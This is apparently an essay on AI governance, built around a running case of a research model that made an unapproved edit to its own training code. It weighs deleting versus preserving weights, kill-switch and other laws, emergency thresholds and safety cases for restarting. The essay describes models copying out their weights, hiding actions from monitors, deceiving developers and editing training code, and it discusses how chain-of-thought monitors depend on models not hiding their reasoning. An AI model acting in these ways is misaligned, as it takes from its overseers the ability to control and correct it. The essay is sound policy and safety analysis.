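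Operators can stop the model first and delete its weights later, but waiting carries a risk. Häggström (2025) argues in *On model weight preservation* that keeping a released model's weights could be unacceptably reckless if the model turns out to have an extreme ability in biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-improvement. His reason is that an outsider might steal the weights, or the model or a related AI might send them out. Restricting access to the weights reduces this risk but does not remove it.

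Even a small risk of theft adds up if the laboratory keeps the file for a long time. At 0.2% every 60 days, the rate used above, the chance of theft over ten years is about 11%. With p at 0.15 and L at $1 billion, the expected loss is about $17 million, more than six times the extra risk of the 60-day study. Storing the file is safer than running the model for the same length of time, but storing it indefinitely can be more dangerous than a short, well-guarded study.

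Deleting the weights would also be expensive if the alarm proved false. Repeating the original training would take all 40,000 accelerators about a year and cost roughly $700 million, at $2 per accelerator per hour. With an 85% chance that the model is harmless, the expected waste is about $600 million. Assuming the same ten-year chance of theft, deletion would be worth that expense only if an escape would cost more than about $35 billion. The laboratory would lose less if it still had a trusted version from before the problem began.

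The laboratory would also lose evidence, because it could no longer test the model under new conditions or check whether a later explanation of the edit was correct. Losing the successor would matter less, because nobody relies on it yet and the engineers could produce a similar model from the saved edit. The evidence probably becomes less valuable as the engineers finish their tests and newer models replace this one. But the risk of theft continues, so deletion is more reasonable after a few years than in the first week. A reader's comment on Häggström's essay suggests a similar compromise: researchers would study the weights in an air-gapped facility and delete them on a fixed date.

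Another objection to deletion is that an AI might have interests of its own. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons are that some users value particular models, researchers can learn from old ones, models that expect replacement may behave dangerously, and, most speculatively, models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps go beyond anything he has seen from other AI laboratories.

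If the laboratory in the running case had made the same promise, it would have to keep the research model, because its staff use it heavily. The promise might not cover the successor, since nobody has put it to significant use. Anthropic's announcement makes no exception for a model that proves dangerous. Häggström argues that the company should break the promise in such a case, and that if the case is plausible enough, it should not have made it. He also rejects preserving weights as a way to keep a model from becoming dangerous, arguing that a developer that has to avoid angering its AI should never have built it.

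Keeping the weights may not protect the AI's welfare. *Model weight preservation* compares them to a person's DNA. If someone stored your DNA and later used it to create a genetic twin, you would not have survived. Unlike DNA, weights also encode a model's psychology, but the essay argues that even an exact psychological double would not be you. If the being that matters is a particular running copy or a single conversation, it may end when the engineers stop that instance, whether or not they keep the weights. The welfare argument would then apply more to shutting down the AI than to deleting its weights.

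The essay still argues that the promise sets a good precedent, partly because people should avoid irreversible actions while they are so uncertain. But it acknowledges that Häggström's concern is fairly compelling, and suggests that a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one. Cost is not much of an obstacle to keeping a single copy. The essay's author asked three AI models, and each estimated that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights would cost less than $100 a year. These estimates are rough and presumably leave out the guards a suspect model would need.

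Anthropic has gone further for one retired model. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It also gave the model a place to publish essays, which the model had requested in an interview. Anthropic remains uncertain about its models' moral status and does not promise to do the same for all of them. A laboratory could hardly give the same access to the public to a model it suspected of uncontrolled self-improvement, but it could interview the model before shutting it down and keep the interview record with the weights.

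## Who can order the isolation, and what must be shown before it ends?

Someone needs the authority to order the isolation, and someone has to decide when the restrictions can end, whether the laboratory in the running case stores the research model or studies it in a sealed room. In the United States, both people would almost certainly work for the company. Congress has passed no law specifically for isolating an AI model, and most of the rules elsewhere concern models a company offers to the public.

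### Who decides inside the company

The engineers on duty have to be able to stop a run without asking anyone. In OpenAI's September incident, a run continued for hours partly because of confusion over whether it should have stopped. Staff also need to know that nobody will punish them for stopping a harmless run, because most alarms may be false.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives roles to three parties above the engineers. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from several departments, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he names, decides and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The committee can also require the company to halt a release, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California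 in October 2025. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so some of this may change.

The advisory group can therefore recommend isolation but cannot order it. The committee's clearest power is over releases, and the laboratory in the running case has not released its research model. A board with the same powers could still overrule an executive who refused to isolate the model, but only if someone told the directors about the edit. The laboratory would need a rule requiring staff to report any unapproved change to the weights or training code directly to the board, perhaps within a day.

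Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share their conclusions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left approval of response plans to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Neither document gives anyone outside the company a veto. Both companies promised to inform the government when a model reached certain capability levels, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

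### How commercial pressure bears on the decision

The executives who can isolate a model are also responsible for the company's revenue. Zhang and colleagues cite the researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that pausing is so expensive that developers have a strong incentive to follow their own safety rules only superficially. He wants developers to have internal auditors. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it cited a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone falls behind rivals that continue.

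Companies sometimes put safety ahead of commercial pressure. Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI gave up plans to release Astra's successor after the model did worse in safety tests. OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that going public now would be inadvisable because of safety concerns.

Isolating one model may also cost less than the $1.9 million a day that 40,000 idle accelerators would waste. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that within a week of OpenAI restricting work on Astra-class models, the computing assigned to them fell by 59.2%. The computing assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the computing in the analysis, and that the total fell by only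 about 2%.

That helps the budget more than it helps safety, because the company went on doing nearly as much AI work as before. In the running case, the laboratory would have to check that nobody was using the freed accelerators to train another successor with the altered code.

### The kill-switch bill

The most direct proposal for government control is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act in proportion to the danger. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and officials would get no direct access to its servers.

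The bill does not mention isolation, but its list of possible actions is not exhaustive, so the secretary could probably order it. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, so it could not delete them while the order applies. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and later go to court, but the order would stay in force while the request for reconsideration is pending. The bill does not specify what the company must show before the restrictions end.

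It is unclear whether the bill would apply to the research model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. However, the bill's text defines a covered technology only by its training cost, which must exceed $100 million. A company qualifies if it offers such a technology to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from it. If the laboratory qualified because of the older model it sells, officials might argue that its research model was covered too.

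The incident would also have to meet the bill's definition. Relevant triggers include hiding an action from a monitoring system, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorized access to the model's own weights. Openly editing training code with a valid credential might not count as any of these. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

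A government order could not replace a quick decision by the company. The bill allows 15 days to report an incident, but the research model's weights could leave the laboratory in 13 minutes.

The fines might not be enough either. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a model would lose more by shutting it down than by paying the fine, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene. DW similarly objects that the law would still rely on profit-seeking companies to cooperate.

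In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### What other laws can require

The FRONTIER Act, another bill from July 2026, would suit the running case better because it covers development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Commerce Department would also license independent organizations to assess developers.

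In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of its two main sponsors, has since been revising it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a report that her version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so she may need fewer Republican votes in the next Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill.

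The US government has used other powers to delay the release of models. Khaleej Times reported in July that the Trump administration had cited national security to block releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Lieu complained in a statement on his bill that the Commerce Department had to use export law awkwardly to hold back Anthropic's models temporarily. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that Trump signed an order in June allowing the government to assess the most advanced systems before their release. Blocking a release protects the public from misuse, but it can leave thousands of instances of the model running inside the company.

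The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a risk across the European Union, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk, possibly by isolating the model. It can also require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act generally exempts research on a model before the company puts it on the market, so it probably would not apply to the research model.

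Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show they comply with the act. Zhang and colleagues list its deadlines for reporting incidents, including two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, a model copying out its own weights is a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the research model hid its edit, the laboratory might have to report the concealment even if the edit alone was not reportable. New York's RAISE Act, which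 takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

Neither state can directly order a developer to isolate a model under these laws. But California requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that had promised to isolate a model after an unapproved change could face a penalty if it failed to do so. The maximum penalty is $1 million, less than the cost of leaving the laboratory's accelerators idle for a day.

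The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so officials cannot use it to compel isolation or a report. Earlier voluntary promises have a mixed record. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop models whose risks they could not keep below their own limits. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 had not published a framework.

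| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What officials could require | Would it reach the research model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Shutdown or another proportionate action, probably including isolation | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee, with a revision in progress | Suspension or restriction of development | Probably, if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
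| EU AI Act | In force | Risk reduction, restriction or withdrawal from the market | Probably not before release |
| California SB 53 | In force | A report | If the incident meets the definition |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A report | If the incident meets the definition |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing | No |

### When an incident becomes an emergency

Officials with the legal power to act would still need to know when to use it. Somani and colleagues examine how developers and governments would detect a loss of control, escalate their response and contain the system, and find no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate, and experts disagree about which warning signs or capabilities matter most.

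They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write escalation procedures and practice them regularly. Governments should consider making incident reports mandatory, track large computing resources, and protect employees who reveal a problem. Protecting employees would be valuable in the running case, because an engineer might be the only person willing to tell officials about the edit.

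Exercises in Europe suggest that the lack of a threshold would delay the response. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Participants also found that a government could not confidently judge the risk if it had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. In the United States, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times for *Infinite Potential*, with participants acting as the National Security Council's committee of senior officials.

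China's emergency system could supply some of the missing structure. Chinese law divides emergency response into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery, and officials have used these phases for natural disasters and epidemics. In 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and a standards committee issued guidelines for AI services that define four levels of severity.

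Zhang and colleagues propose adding frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to taking specific measures if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Regulators could refuse to register a new model unless its developer had such a policy and had tested the model for catastrophic risks. During an emergency, the developer could suspend public and internal access to the model, while computing companies cut off its access to the hardware it would need to spread.

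The plan's main advantage is that people would choose the threshold before the emergency. It also usefully mentions internal access, since the research model has no public users. But China's registration system applies to public services, so the laboratory might not have to show anyone its policy before using the model internally. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these policies mainly help with prevention and early warning, and may work poorly against risks that nobody foresaw.

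### What a safety case for restarting has to show

Under Gruetzemacher's rule, responders must remove the threat before they relax containment. This is hard to do because a faulty model may behave normally for a long time. The laboratory would need a safety case, a type of argument that developers have borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It would begin with a precise claim, for example that 50 instances of the research model can run on the main cluster without access to training code. The engineers would then have to support that claim in five ways.

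**The engineers have found the cause.** They need to test their explanation, even if it is plausible. If they think a faulty reward taught the model to edit its training code, they should be able to reproduce the behavior in a small model trained with that reward, and prevent it by changing the reward. They also need to explain the jump in scores, which may have had a different cause.

**They have removed the fault.** Suppose the model tries to edit the code in one of every 1,000 long tasks. If the engineers test it on 100 of these tasks, they have a 90% chance of missing the fault. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 tasks in a row without an attempt. At an hour per task, this would take the single instance in the sealed facility 125 days. A hundred instances could finish in 30 hours, but they would need the larger cluster that the laboratory is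 trying to keep the model away from. The engineers could add instances in stages while keeping the training code locked.

**The engineers have accounted for every copy.** They cannot prove that no unknown copy exists, so the safety case should include an estimate of how much data could have left without a record.

**They have tested the containment again.** The earlier calculations assumed a 2% chance of escape over 60 days. To show with 95% confidence that the true chance was no higher, the laboratory would need about 150 separate 60-day trials without an escape, or roughly 25 years of running. So it would have to rely mostly on the design of the barriers and on deliberate attacks against them, which can expose a weakness much sooner than waiting for the model to find it.

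**Someone outside the company must check the evidence before the isolation ends.** These outsiders should be able to choose some of the tests, because the engineers who built the barriers may have missed a weakness in the design and then missed it again in their own tests.

After its September incident, OpenAI met some of these requirements, including a new test of its containment. But its stated condition for resuming training was confidence in its additional safeguards, and the company itself judged whether it had met that condition. METR and Redwood Research had not verified its fixes when training resumed. OpenAI also had an easier task than the laboratory in the running case would have, because it was dealing with unauthorized internet access and did not have to explain an unexpected gain in capability.

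### Pachocki's shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers across the industry agree on a limit to their models' capability and not exceed it until they can monitor model behavior better, according to Exame. They would also have to agree on how to measure progress and what they must demonstrate before going further. One example of what they could demonstrate is an alternative to current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The Next Web explains that those monitors depend on developers leaving the reasoning unsupervised during training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

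One of his proposed measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5.

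Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2), but does not know what they would be. That range is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit.

A limit based only on perplexity would be easy to get around, sometimes by accident. Developers use different data, so their perplexity figures are not directly comparable. Later stages of training can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured in the first stage. If the unapproved edit in the running case affected one of those later stages, the successor could have become much more capable without crossing the limit. Pachocki therefore suggests combining several measures.

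Pachocki's proposal for a shared limit and OpenAI's restart conditions address different problems. A shared limit could reduce the pressure to restart early, because rivals would be waiting too, but it would not show whether a particular model was safe to restart. It also depends on competitors agreeing, and Pachocki announced no agreement between companies when he published the proposal.

Pachocki had already called for voluntary slowdowns in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). The online commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* interprets his plan as ultimately depending on AI systems that do safety research. A laboratory that followed such a plan would have to exclude the research model and closely related models from that work.

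### Who should judge the restart

The obvious objection is that the developer decides for itself whether it can restart. It pays for the delay, knows the most about the model and chooses which results to publish. Even honest staff may accept weak evidence after weeks of waiting. An outside check would also help the developer, since regulators and customers would have less reason to doubt its account.

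Developers can reply that outsiders lack access and act too slowly. A regulator may have no one who understands the training code, and investigators from METR and Redwood needed six days at OpenAI to study one incident. If engineers had needed to wait for the investigators' approval before cutting the network links, the model could have sent out its weights hundreds of times.

The argument about speed is strong when isolation begins but much weaker when it ends. The model can stay in storage during the review, and the laboratory can use most of the accelerators for other work. At the sealed facility, where staff cost $5 million a year, a two-week review would add about $190,000 in wages. The laboratory would also lose two weeks of the model's research, which might be worth much more, but the delay would not be dangerous.

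Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could learn its systems before anything goes wrong and see the original logs. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having them, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But the evaluators might hesitate to criticize a company that could end their access, so their contract should let them report concerns directly to the board and, where the law allows, to a regulator.

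The laboratory could then make isolation easier to start than to end, as in the Guillotine design. A single engineer could cut the links, but a restart would need approval from the chief executive, the board's safety committee and an embedded evaluator. If the evaluator refused, the model would stay isolated until the company produced better evidence.
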